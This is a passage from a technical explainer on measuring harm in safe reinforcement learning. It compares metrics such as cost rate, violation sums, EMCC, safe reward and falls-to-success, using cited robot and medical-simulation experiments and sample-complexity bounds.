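| Total cost | Add up all cost in the run | 40 | 40 |
| Cost rate | Divide total cost by the number of steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cancelling violation | Add up cost minus budget over all episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Non-cancelling violation | Add up only the amounts above budget | 0 | 20 |
| Average of the worst episodes | Average the costlier half of the episodes | 10 | 20 |
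| Longest unsafe stretch | Divide its length by the episode's length | 1% | 20% |
| Episodes with no cost | Divide their number by all episodes | 0% | 50% |

The runs tie on three measures, X looks safer on three, and Y looks safer on the last. Which run did more harm depends on what a unit of cost represents. If every unsafe step breaks a vase, both runs broke 40 vases. If the cost marks time that a motor spends overheating, Y is worse, because the motor can't cool during an unbroken stretch. But if a single contact ruins a sterile sample and each episode handles one sample, X ruined four samples and Y ruined two.

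### The case for cost rate

Total cost counts every recorded harm, but a longer run usually has a higher total even if the agent behaves better. Cost rate corrects for this. Ray and colleagues chose it for Safety Gym, although they called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

Their main argument for cost rate is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events in the same number of steps. They also prefer it to measures that count only the excess over budget, because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk, whether or not they fall within the budget. Cost rate is also easy to compare with the budget. If ρ is the cost rate, T the average episode length and d the budget, training episodes were within budget on average when ρT ≤ d. For both X and Y, ρT = 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is just within budget.

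The argument for counting cost within the budget is hard to reconcile with Ray and colleagues' own view that a safety requirement has a saturation point. If reducing contacts below 25 per episode has no real benefit, a run that averages 5 contacts is no safer than one that averages 20, though its cost rate is a quarter as high. Cost rate is a more sensible measure when the budget is a compromise and every contact still does some damage.

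Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate has two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings up and down can have the same rate as a steady one, as with Y and X, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. A much longer run can also obscure harm from early in training, because the rate averages cost over the whole run.

To see how strong this dilution can be, suppose two robots train in episodes of 1,000 steps. One makes 100 contacts in each of its first 100 episodes and 5 in each later one, while the other makes 5 in every episode. After 1,000 episodes, their cost rates are 0.0145 and 0.005, so the first robot's rate is almost three times the second's. After 10,000 episodes, the rates are 0.00595 and 0.005, so the first robot's is only 19% higher. At both points, the first robot has made 9,500 more contacts than the second.

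*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots violations both as a rolling rate over recent training and as an average since the start. Its proposed method had visibly fewer violations early on, but the cumulative curves moved closer together later. The rolling rate shows when the harm happened, and reporting total cost as well keeps that harm visible when a long run lowers the average. Cost rates can be compared fairly only between runs of about the same length.

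### Letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones

If C is the cost of episode k and the run has K episodes, the two forms of violation are

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d), \qquad V^{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,C_k-d).$$

The cancelling form, V, adds little to cost rate. It equals K(ρT − d), so it ranks runs in the same order as cost rate when they have the same budget and the same number and length of episodes. With the non-cancelling form, V⁺, very safe episodes later in training can't offset early harm, as *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains. When there are several constraints, that paper reports only the largest violation. A robot that far exceeds its contact budget could therefore exceed its speed budget by almost as much without changing the score.

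Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, show how much the cancelling and non-cancelling sums can differ. If cost alternates between 10 above and 10 below the budget for 1,000 rounds, the cancelling sum never exceeds 10, but the non-cancelling sum reaches 5,000. They also compared algorithms that choose between ready-made controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. Existing methods, which adjust the weight on cost using cancelling violation, had 6 to 9 times as much non-cancelling violation as a method designed to limit it.

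In both papers, C is the expected cost of the policy used in an episode, not the cost the evaluator observes. Suppose Y used one policy throughout, with an equal chance of costing 0 or 20 in each episode. Its expected cost is 10, so its non-cancelling violation is 0, but using the observed costs gives 20. On average, using observed costs can only raise the total, because low-cost episodes no longer offset high-cost ones.

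An evaluator can reduce this effect by averaging several episodes before subtracting the budget, but that can hide real variation in behaviour. If the evaluator averages Y's episodes in pairs, both averages are 10 and the measured violation disappears. A figure for non-cancelling violation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of episodes in each average.

*CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, divides the average excess by the budget, so tasks with different budgets are easier to compare. Y scores 0.5 if each episode counts separately. In tests with ten runs per task, P3O, a constrained variant of PPO, had the highest violation on seven of the eight tasks. On one of them, a humanoid robot task with a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the budget.

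Violation can also accumulate within an episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, compare the expected cost of each action with a limit for that step and add up the excesses, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one, even in the same episode. This suits harms for which no amount is acceptable, but if the limit is zero and the costs are deterministic, the sum equals the total cost, which is 40 for both X and Y.

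Zhang and colleagues report a violation rate, which is the share of training episodes over budget, and a violation magnitude, which is the average excess in those episodes. For Y, these are 50% and 10. The magnitude can get worse when the agent improves. If ten episodes exceed the budget by 2 and one exceeds it by 30, the average excess is about 4.5. If the agent then learns to avoid the ten small violations, the average rises to 30. The two figures are therefore useful only together.

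### Cost-free episodes and bad episodes

For some harms, even one violation is too many. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, introduce an algorithm for such problems and two measures to go with it. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average return after replacing the return of every episode with any cost by zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i=0],$$

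where R and C are the return and cost of episode i, N is the number of episodes, and the last term is 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise. If every episode in X and Y has a return of 12, X has a safe reward of 0 and Y has 6.

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other constrained algorithms with the budget set to zero. The table gives results for SB-TRPO and two of the others on a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal.

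| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |

CUP has the highest return of the three, but most of it comes from unsafe episodes. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward even though it incurs cost in two thirds of its episodes, so a high safe reward does not mean that an algorithm is safe. Wagner and colleagues therefore highlight the best safe reward only among algorithms with a safety probability of at least 50%.

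Safe reward also has a flaw when returns are negative, because it counts each unsafe episode as zero instead of as a loss. On a task in which the robot pushes a box, a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of −3.4 and a safety probability of 79%, but its safe reward was −2.7, which is better than its return. Measuring return from a baseline that no episode falls below would avoid this.

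Safety probability doesn't measure how much harm an unsafe episode does. On a task in which a small car pushes a box, P3O had a higher safety probability than SB-TRPO (76% compared with 71%) but twice the average cost (28 compared with 14). The difference in safety probability is within the variation between runs, but the disagreement is the same as between X and Y.

The average cost of the worst episodes shows how unevenly harm is spread across episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports this average for trained policies on several tasks. On one goal-reaching task, the constrained algorithm CPO had an average cost of 42.6 over all episodes and 85.2 over the worst half. The second figure is twice the first, so the other half must have had no cost, much like Y.

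Over a whole training run, the worst episodes often come from the beginning, so this measure is less vulnerable to dilution than cost rate. But it doesn't reflect how common bad episodes are beyond the chosen share. If the evaluator averages the worst 10%, a run in which 10% of episodes have a cost of 60 gets the same score as one in which 30% do.

### Unbroken stretches of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation is more harmful than a few brief ones, and also less informative. An agent that briefly crosses the edge of an unsafe area learns where the edge is, whereas one that stays deep inside learns little about it. Their measure is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

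$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{n_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big],$$

where D is a batch of episodes collected between policy updates, n is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode τ, and l is the episode's length. Computing it takes five steps.

1. Choose which part of training to score. Eckel and colleagues score each third separately, so that later episodes can't dilute early harm.
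2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. For each batch, keep the largest of these values.
4. Decide what share of the highest batch values to keep, such as the worst 10%.
5. Average the values that remain.

The experiments compared five algorithms on seven tasks, with three runs each. Four of the tasks are levels of Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular unsafe area without entering the area. The other three come from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Three pairs of results show how EMCC and cost rate can conflict.

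| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, hardest level | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, hardest level | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Moving in a circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Moving in a circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Reaching a goal | CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
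| Reaching a goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but by the last third of training WCSAC's EMCC is two and a half times CPO's. On the task of moving in a circle, SAC-Lagrangian has about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian but a lower EMCC in every third of training. On the goal-reaching task, CPO has the lowest cost rate of the five algorithms but a higher EMCC than SAC-Lagrangian.

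These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the algorithms collect data in different batch sizes. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, and the other three collected one. Step 3 keeps only the worst episode in a batch, so larger batches tend to give higher scores. In run Y, for example, if each episode is its own batch, the batch values are 0%, 20%, 0% and 20%, and their average is 10%. With two episodes per batch, both values are 20%, so the average doubles to 20% even though the agent behaved identically.

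CPO had the lower EMCC in Circle2D despite its larger batches, which makes that result more convincing. In the other two comparisons, the algorithm with the larger batches had the higher EMCC, so batch size could explain some of the difference in EMCC. Using the same batch size for every algorithm when computing EMCC would remove this effect.

EMCC can also give a good, low score to an agent that crosses an unsafe area quickly. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to ignore the constraint and go straight through. On the hardest level, its trained policy spent 9 of every 50 steps in the unsafe area, although the limit was 5. Because nine steps is only 18% of an episode, its EMCC in the last third was 0.19, the lowest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues point out that this failure is easy to spot if the evaluator also plots cost, because the cost settles at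 a constant level above the limit.

A single safe step can also change an episode's score. An episode with 20 unsafe steps in a row scores twice as high as one with 10 unsafe steps, a safe one and 10 more unsafe ones, though the harm may be almost the same. Because EMCC uses only the longest unsafe stretch in each episode, it doesn't reflect how many others there were.

### Duration, peak and accumulated severity

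A count of unsafe steps doesn't show how far each one exceeded the limit. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measure this for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An agent chooses treatments over 96 hours. Blood lactate, which can rise when organs are short of oxygen, counts as unsafe at 4 millimoles per litre or more.

They use four safety measures: the share of time spent below the limit, the number of hours at or above it, the highest level reached, and the accumulated excess. If L(t) is the lactate level at time t, the accumulated excess is

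$$\int_0^{96}\max(0,\,L(t)-4)\,dt.$$

Accumulated excess combines the duration and severity of a violation. With a lactate limit of 4, a patient whose lactate stays at 5 for 10 hours has an accumulated excess of 10, and so does one whose lactate stays at 9 for 2 hours. The measure therefore counts one hour at 5 units over the limit as no worse than five hours at 1 unit over, which may be medically wrong.

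Wang and colleagues found that policies can rank differently on treatment effectiveness and safety. They measured effectiveness with a version of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, so lower is better. An algorithm with no safety constraint had the best average score across 70 patients, 5.39, and kept lactate below the limit 90.3% of the time. A policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had a worse score, 6.41, but kept lactate below the limit 97.5% of the time.

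Their results also show conflicts between the safety measures. The table compares that TRPO-Lagrangian policy, which adjusted treatment at fixed times, with a version that chose when to adjust it.

| Average per patient | Fixed times | Chosen times |
|---|---|---|
| Time below the limit | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Hours at or above the limit | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Highest lactate level | 2.66 | 2.54 |
| Accumulated excess | 4.42 | 4.02 |

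The policy with fixed times is better on the first two measures and worse on the others. The first two always rank the policies the same way, because every patient's treatment lasts 96 hours. The differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, so these results aren't enough to determine which policy is safer.

Averaging can also obscure high individual levels. Both averages are well below the limit of 4 because most patients never reached it, though a few went far above it. Reporting the share of patients who exceeded the limit and the highest level among them would be more informative.

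Wang and colleagues measure lactate throughout the 96 hours, not just when the agent makes a decision. When decision times are fixed, the agent decides every 4.8 hours, so lactate could stay above the limit for 3 hours and return to normal before the next decision. The cost signal used in training is computed only at decision times, so it would not include this violation. MedGym's scores describe trained policies, but an evaluator could apply the same four measures to every training episode.

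None of this is possible if the cost records only whether a violation happened. Safety Gym's costs do this by default, so brushing against a vase counts the same as smashing into it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, describes two successful attempts with peak contact forces of 201 and 500 newtons. Both exceed a 200-newton limit, so a yes-or-no score would be the same for each. The benchmark adds a severity index based on each attempt's worst violation, with safe attempts scoring zero.

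The average of that index equals the share of unsafe attempts multiplied by their average severity. An agent that is unsafe in 20% of attempts with an average severity of 0.1 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that is unsafe in 2% with a severity of 1, so the two factors are worth reporting separately. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead averages severity over time, measured as the number of degrees a balanced pole tilts beyond a 7-degree margin.

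### Harm that never enters the count

Early termination can make a dangerous agent look safe. If a robot falls over after 20 steps and was speeding for 10 of them, its episode has a cost of 10. If another robot stays up for 1,000 steps and speeds for 50 of them, its episode has a cost of 50. Cost per episode makes the robot that fell look safer, although it was speeding half the time and the other only 5% of the time. Cost rate corrects for the shorter episode, but it leaves out the fall unless the designer assigns a cost to falling.

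Eckel and colleagues found this pattern with a simulated hopping robot that has a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, an algorithm that uses a log barrier, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian also had a higher EMCC, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. They conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at this stage, though TRPO-Lagrangian's larger batches may account for the gap. By the last third, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower EMCC, at 0.24 compared with 0.90 for SAC-LB.

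*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, notes that an agent may also look safe only because it stalled before it had an opportunity to commit a violation. For example, a robot can't drop a cup that it never picks up. If one robot picks up 10 cups and drops 1, while another picks up 90 and drops 3, the first drops fewer cups but is three times as likely to drop one it picks up. SafeManip therefore also reports violations per opportunity and how far each policy got through the task.

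Many papers count harm only in test episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks one saved policy from each training run and tests it for 1,000 episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) also measures its violation rate in separate test episodes, and counts an episode as unsafe if it has any violation. Wagner and colleagues average over the last 50 training episodes. They assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no damage. Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything an agent experiences if it learns in the real world.

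*CSPO* (2026) reports how often average cost exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. The robot from the opening section had a final policy within the budget, but its run as a whole exceeded it. All its bad episodes happened in the first 20% of training, so it would have no violations by this measure. *CSPO* also measures how long an agent takes to get back within the limit after a violation begins, which would be informative here if it included the start of training.

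Data cleaning can also remove the worst harm from the results. OmniSafe's documentation compares training runs by their largest violation and by how often cost stays within the limit. Its plots suggest that PID control greatly reduces the extremes seen with PPO-Lagrangian. In the *Saute RL* tests, however, the worst 1% of episodes had higher costs with the PID version. OmniSafe's plots leave out data more than three standard deviations from the average, so the largest violations may be missing from its comparison.

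## Relating harm to learning progress

An agent that never moves scores well on almost every measure of harm. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a fallback policy that took over whenever the robot strayed too far from its standing pose. They came close to producing a motionless agent when they set a very tight limit on straying. The robot fell only 4 times on average in 8 million training steps, but its return was 990, about what it would earn by standing still, since it receives 1 per step for staying upright and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. When the limit started tight and loosened during training, the robot fell 866 times and reached a return of 2,698.

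A useful score therefore has to set harm against what the agent learned. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Measure | What it reports | Whose harm it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per violation | Completed tasks divided by violations | The whole training run so far |
| Safety gained per unit of return lost | Percentage cut in cost divided by percentage cut in return | The final policy |
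| Severity at equal return | How bad violations are among policies that perform equally well | Policies saved during training |
| Falls-to-success | Falls before the return reaches a threshold and stays there | Training up to that point |

### Successes per violation

An early version of the ratio comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*. Their algorithm trains one policy for the task and hands control to a fallback policy when a critic rates the proposed action as too risky. They tested it on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Every violation ended the episode. After each episode, they computed

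$$\frac{S+1}{V+1},$$

where S is the number of successes so far and V the number of violations. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. They tuned every algorithm to maximise this ratio, and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best algorithm in simulation and 3 times as high on the arm.

The ratio is unstable when violations are rare. A robot with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no violations, 50 if it has one and 33 if it has two. Two equally safe algorithms could easily differ by one or two violations through luck. After 20 violations, one more lowers the score by less than 5%, from 4.76 to 4.55, although it does as much damage as the first. Plots of the ratio over training therefore have a sawtooth shape, climbing slowly as successes accumulate and dropping suddenly at each violation.

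The ratio can also improve while the agent becomes more dangerous, if successes grow proportionally faster than violations. Suppose a robot has 9 successes and 4 violations after 50 episodes, for a score of 10/5 = 2. After 300 episodes it has 199 successes and 39 violations, for a score of 200/40 = 5. The score has more than doubled, but 14% of the last 250 episodes ended in a violation, compared with 8% of the first 50.

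An algorithm that does nothing scores 1, which is higher than the score for one with 49 successes and 99 violations. That ranking may be right, but the ratio is also the same for 9 successes with no violations as for 999 successes with 99 violations, and few designers would consider those two results equally good.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also report successes and violations separately. An evaluator should rely on the separate counts when violations are few, when runs differ in length, or when extra successes can't make up for a violation. The ratio is more informative when violations limit training. For example, a laboratory that can break no more than 20 grippers wants to know how much progress it will make per broken gripper.

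### Safety gained per unit of return lost

A different ratio compares a safe algorithm with one that has no constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, introduce SafeQIL, which learns from 40 human demonstrations of safe behaviour and never observes the cost. They score a trained policy by

$$\rho = \frac{(C_0-C)/C_0}{(R_0-R)/R_0},$$

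where C and R are its average cost and return, and C₀ and R₀ are those of SAC, a standard algorithm with no constraint. On a goal-reaching task, SAC had a return of 27.5 and a cost of 49.2, while SafeQIL had a return of 5.3 and a cost of 34.2. SafeQIL therefore cut cost by 30% and return by 81%, which gives a ratio of 0.38. That was the best score of any algorithm on the task.

This ratio does not solve the problem of the motionless agent. A robot that stayed still would have no return and no cost, a 100% reduction in each, so it would score 1. That is higher than any algorithm in the experiment scored on two of the four tasks.

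Policies that fail at the task can also score fairly well. On a button-pressing task where SAC's return was 19.5, SafeQIL ended with a return of −3.8 and a ratio of 0.64. SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations, had a return of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.68. Both ratios are well above the 0.38 that SafeQIL scored on the goal-reaching task, where it made some progress.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a pessimistic version, which adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one from each average return. This reverses the order on the button task, where SafeQIL scores 0.39 and SAC-GAIL scores 0.34. Neither order is reliable, because each algorithm had only three training runs and the standard deviations are about as large as the average costs.

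The ratio is misleading when its denominator, the loss of return, is small. An algorithm that cuts cost by 10% and return by 1% scores 10, whereas one that cuts cost by 90% and return by 15% scores 6. An algorithm that cuts cost and raises return gets a negative score, although it is better on both counts. Percentages also become extreme when R₀ is close to zero. On a box-pushing task, SAC's return was 1.5, so an algorithm with a return of −9.05 was counted as losing 703% of it. Plotting cost against return, with SAC as one of the points, would avoid these problems.

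### Severity at equal return

An evaluator can compare harm only among policies that perform equally well, which avoids the need for a ratio. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* does this for a cart that balances a pole, where the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, capped at 500. The researchers saved each algorithm's policy every 100 episodes, sorted the saved policies into bins by return, and averaged the largest pole angle within each bin.

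The paper's own algorithm had smaller angles than the alternatives in most bins, including the one at 500. CQL, an algorithm that assigns low values to unfamiliar actions, also had small angles in several settings, but matching by return shows that these came with low returns. An average over all its policies might have made CQL look like the safest algorithm.

The low-return bins are harder to interpret. An episode ends early only if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. If policies in a low-return bin have small pole angles, many of their episodes must have ended with the cart running off the track, a failure that the pole angle doesn't measure. Some bins are also empty for some algorithms, so those algorithms can't be compared with others in those bins.

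Equal-return comparisons also ignore how much harm each algorithm did in training before it reached that return.

### Falls-to-success, step by step

Daneshmand and colleagues relate harm to learning progress with falls-to-success, the number of times an agent falls during training before it succeeds. They define success as reaching a chosen return.

1. **Smooth the return curve.** Replace each recorded return with the average of the most recent ones, using a window of about 5% of the recorded points.
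2. **Find a lasting crossing.** Look for the first point at which the smoothed curve reaches the threshold and stays at or above it for a full window.
3. **Count the falls.** Add up all falls from the start of training to that point.
4. **Repeat.** Do this for every run and for seven thresholds.
5. **Report two numbers per threshold.** Give the share of runs that succeeded and the average falls among them. The average is an interquartile mean, which uses only the middle half of the values.

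On Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, ordinary PPO succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the crossing had to last, but would have succeeded in all 10 if one brief crossing had been enough.

Excluding runs that never succeed can make an algorithm look safer than it is. Suppose algorithm P succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, after 20 falls each, and falls 500 times in each of the other 7 without succeeding. Algorithm Q succeeds in all 10 runs after 40 falls each. If the evaluator drops the failed runs, P looks twice as safe as Q. Scoring each failed run by its total number of falls would fix this case, but an agent that stood still throughout training would then get a perfect score of zero.

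Daneshmand and colleagues instead treat failed runs as censored, a term from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their exact survival time is unknown, but it is at least as long as the study. Similarly, each of P's failed runs needed more than 500 falls to succeed, if it could have succeeded at all. P's result is then 20 falls with 3 successes out of 10, and Q's is 40 falls with 10 out of 10.

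Using several thresholds matters because any single one is somewhat arbitrary. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Daneshmand and colleagues took their main threshold of 4,800 from the standard version of the task, where high returns are easier to reach because a fall doesn't end the episode. No algorithm's average return reached 4,800 in their own version.

### What the SafeExplorer experiment found

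SafeExplorer modifies PPO for training with a fallback policy. PPO assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action, which is false whenever the fallback policy is in control. SafeExplorer therefore leaves out the fallback policy's actions when it adjusts the action probabilities, but still counts their effect on the return. It also trains the main policy to imitate the fallback policy, but only when the fallback policy prevented a fall.

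The experiment used HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, with ten runs per algorithm on each. Two of the alternatives, Recovery RL and Safe Legged, had the same fallback policy as SafeExplorer. Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt both on top of PPO and left out parts of the originals, including Recovery RL's risk critic, so the results are weak evidence about the original algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian had a budget of 0.05 falls per episode and no fallback policy. The table shows average falls over all of training, and the final return on Ant.

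| Algorithm | HalfCheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, rebuilt | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, rebuilt | 1,135 | 5,410 | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on Go1. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the main threshold of 2,250 in all ten runs, while the other five algorithms never reached it. This result is more impressive because Ant's fallback policy is unreliable, with 8.7% of its interventions ending in a fall. Variants of SafeExplorer that did not restrict imitation to successful recoveries reached the threshold in at most 2 of 10 runs.

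On HalfCheetah, the safest algorithm depends on the return threshold. PPO-Lagrangian is the best choice at 2,400, the lowest threshold, where it succeeded in all ten runs after a single fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine after eight falls. From 2,850 upwards, no algorithm had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. The order changes because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO mostly failed to reach the higher thresholds. Their final returns averaged about 2,750, compared with 3,855 for SafeExplorer.

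Even at 4,800, the comparison isn't simple. Safe Legged succeeded in more runs than SafeExplorer (5 versus 3), but its successful runs took 80 to 698 falls, compared with 11 to 47 for SafeExplorer.

On Go1, CPO did worse than unconstrained PPO. It fell more than twice as often over the whole run and earned about a tenth of the return. By the end of training, it fell in 96% of episodes, despite a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the budget, with falls in 38% of episodes. Daneshmand and colleagues blame the delay built into penalties rather than tuning, but their experiment can't rule out poor tuning because they ran both algorithms on mostly default settings.

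Falls-to-success also omits falls that happen after success. With SafeExplorer, Ant fell about 24 times and Go1 154 times before reaching the main threshold, but each robot had fallen more than 800 times by the end of training. If training continues after the threshold, the evaluator should also report total falls.

### Falls by the fallback policy

All of SafeExplorer's results assume that a fallback policy already exists. Daneshmand and colleagues had to train one for each robot, starting it in awkward positions so that it would learn to recover, and it fell many times in the process. If F is the number of falls in a SafeExplorer run, B the number in a PPO run, P the number while training the fallback policy and n the number of runs that use it, the overall reduction is

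$$\frac{B}{F + P/n}.$$

| Robot | Falls while training the fallback policy | Reduction without them | Reduction with them, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

Reusing the fallback policy spreads the falls from training it over more runs. On Ant, the reduction rises to about 14 times with 10 runs and 29 times with 40. But for a team that wants to train one robot once, the last column of the table is the relevant one. It shows 18,589 total falls for SafeExplorer on Ant, 22 times as many as for CPO, although SafeExplorer's return is more than twice as high.

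These totals count only up to the version of the fallback policy that the researchers used, which was not the last one they trained. Counting to the end of the policy's training raises Ant's figure from 17,723 to 21,425 and lowers the reduction from 2.0 to 1.7. The higher figure is fairer if the researchers had to keep training to find the best version.

Falls while training the fallback policy and falls while training the main policy may not be equally harmful. For example, a team could train the fallback policy in a simulator or with the robot in a harness, then train the main policy on the open floor. Reporting separate totals for each phase would let readers apply their own weights and see whether the fallback policy's training was safe enough to do on a real robot.

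The returns also depend on the fallback policy, which was available throughout training. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched it off at the end of training, HalfCheetah and Ant did just as well. Go1's return was about 11% lower, and the robot fell in 39% of episodes. A Go1 run that passes the threshold therefore shows that the two policies succeed together, and the robot would still need both after training.

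A poor fallback policy can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues tested candidate fallback policies on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, from 200 positions that nearly always led to a fall without help. The best candidate prevented 97% of these falls. Training with it led to 9,634 falls, compared with 37,954 for PPO, but the return was 25% lower. Training with a candidate that prevented 72% of the test falls led to about 120,000 falls, and the walker learned almost nothing. Testing that candidate would have caused only about 56 falls.

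## How much extra data strict safety requires

Experiments like the one with SafeExplorer show how caution affected learning on a few robots, but they can't separate the effects of caution from the flaws of a particular algorithm. For simple problems, mathematicians can calculate the minimum amount of data any algorithm would need.

The usual measure is sample complexity, the number of training episodes (or single steps, in some papers) an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. In a CMDP, "nearly optimal" has two meanings. Both require the policy's return to be within a small error ε of the return of the best policy that meets the constraint. Relaxed feasibility allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by up to ε, while strict feasibility does not allow it to exceed the budget at all. With a budget of 25 contacts and ε = 1, a policy that averages 25.8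 contacts can pass the relaxed test but fails the strict one.

### The price of ruling out small violations

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows as

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ (relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\;\text{ (strict)}.$$

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms.

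The relaxed formula is the same as the best possible one for an unconstrained problem, so a designer who can tolerate small violations needs almost no extra data to handle the constraint. The strict formula is larger by a factor of H²/ζ².

| Steps per episode, H | Slater constant, ζ | H²/ζ² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1,600 |

The last row uses the numbers for the vase-avoiding robot from the opening section. The robot can avoid all contact by keeping to the edge of the floor, so ζ equals its whole budget of 25, which is only 2.5% of the highest possible cost.

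Because a policy's cost cannot be negative, ζ never exceeds the budget. When the budget is zero, ζ is also zero and the strict formula has no finite value. The formula is therefore uninformative for problems like those Wagner and colleagues used to test SB-TRPO, where any contact counts as a failure.

### Where the Slater constant comes from

Early in training, the agent's cost estimates are poor, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps them low to encourage exploration. To compensate, it plans with a cost budget of d − Δ instead of d. Two calculations give the size of Δ and the length of training.

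The first concerns lost return. Suppose an agent follows the best policy most of the time and the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. The best policy costs at most d and the safest costs d − ζ, so the average cost is at most d − Δ. Each switch to the safest policy loses at most H in return, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep that loss to ε/2, Liu and colleagues set

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

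With H = 20 and ε = 1, Δ is 0.05 contacts when ζ = 2 and 0.0125 when ζ = 0.5.

The second calculation gives the number of episodes needed. Over K episodes, estimation errors can push total cost above the tightened budget by roughly √(SAH³K), while tightening the budget by Δ per episode leaves a total margin of KΔ. The margin grows faster than the errors and catches up when K = SAH³/Δ². Substituting the value of Δ gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which matches the strict formula except for the factor of 4. Cutting ζ to a quarter of its value also cuts Δ to a quarter and makes training 16 times longer.

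Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm can loosen the budget by ε/2 instead of tightening it. Loosening the budget doesn't reduce the return, so the amount of data required doesn't depend on ζ.

### A scaling law, not a forecast

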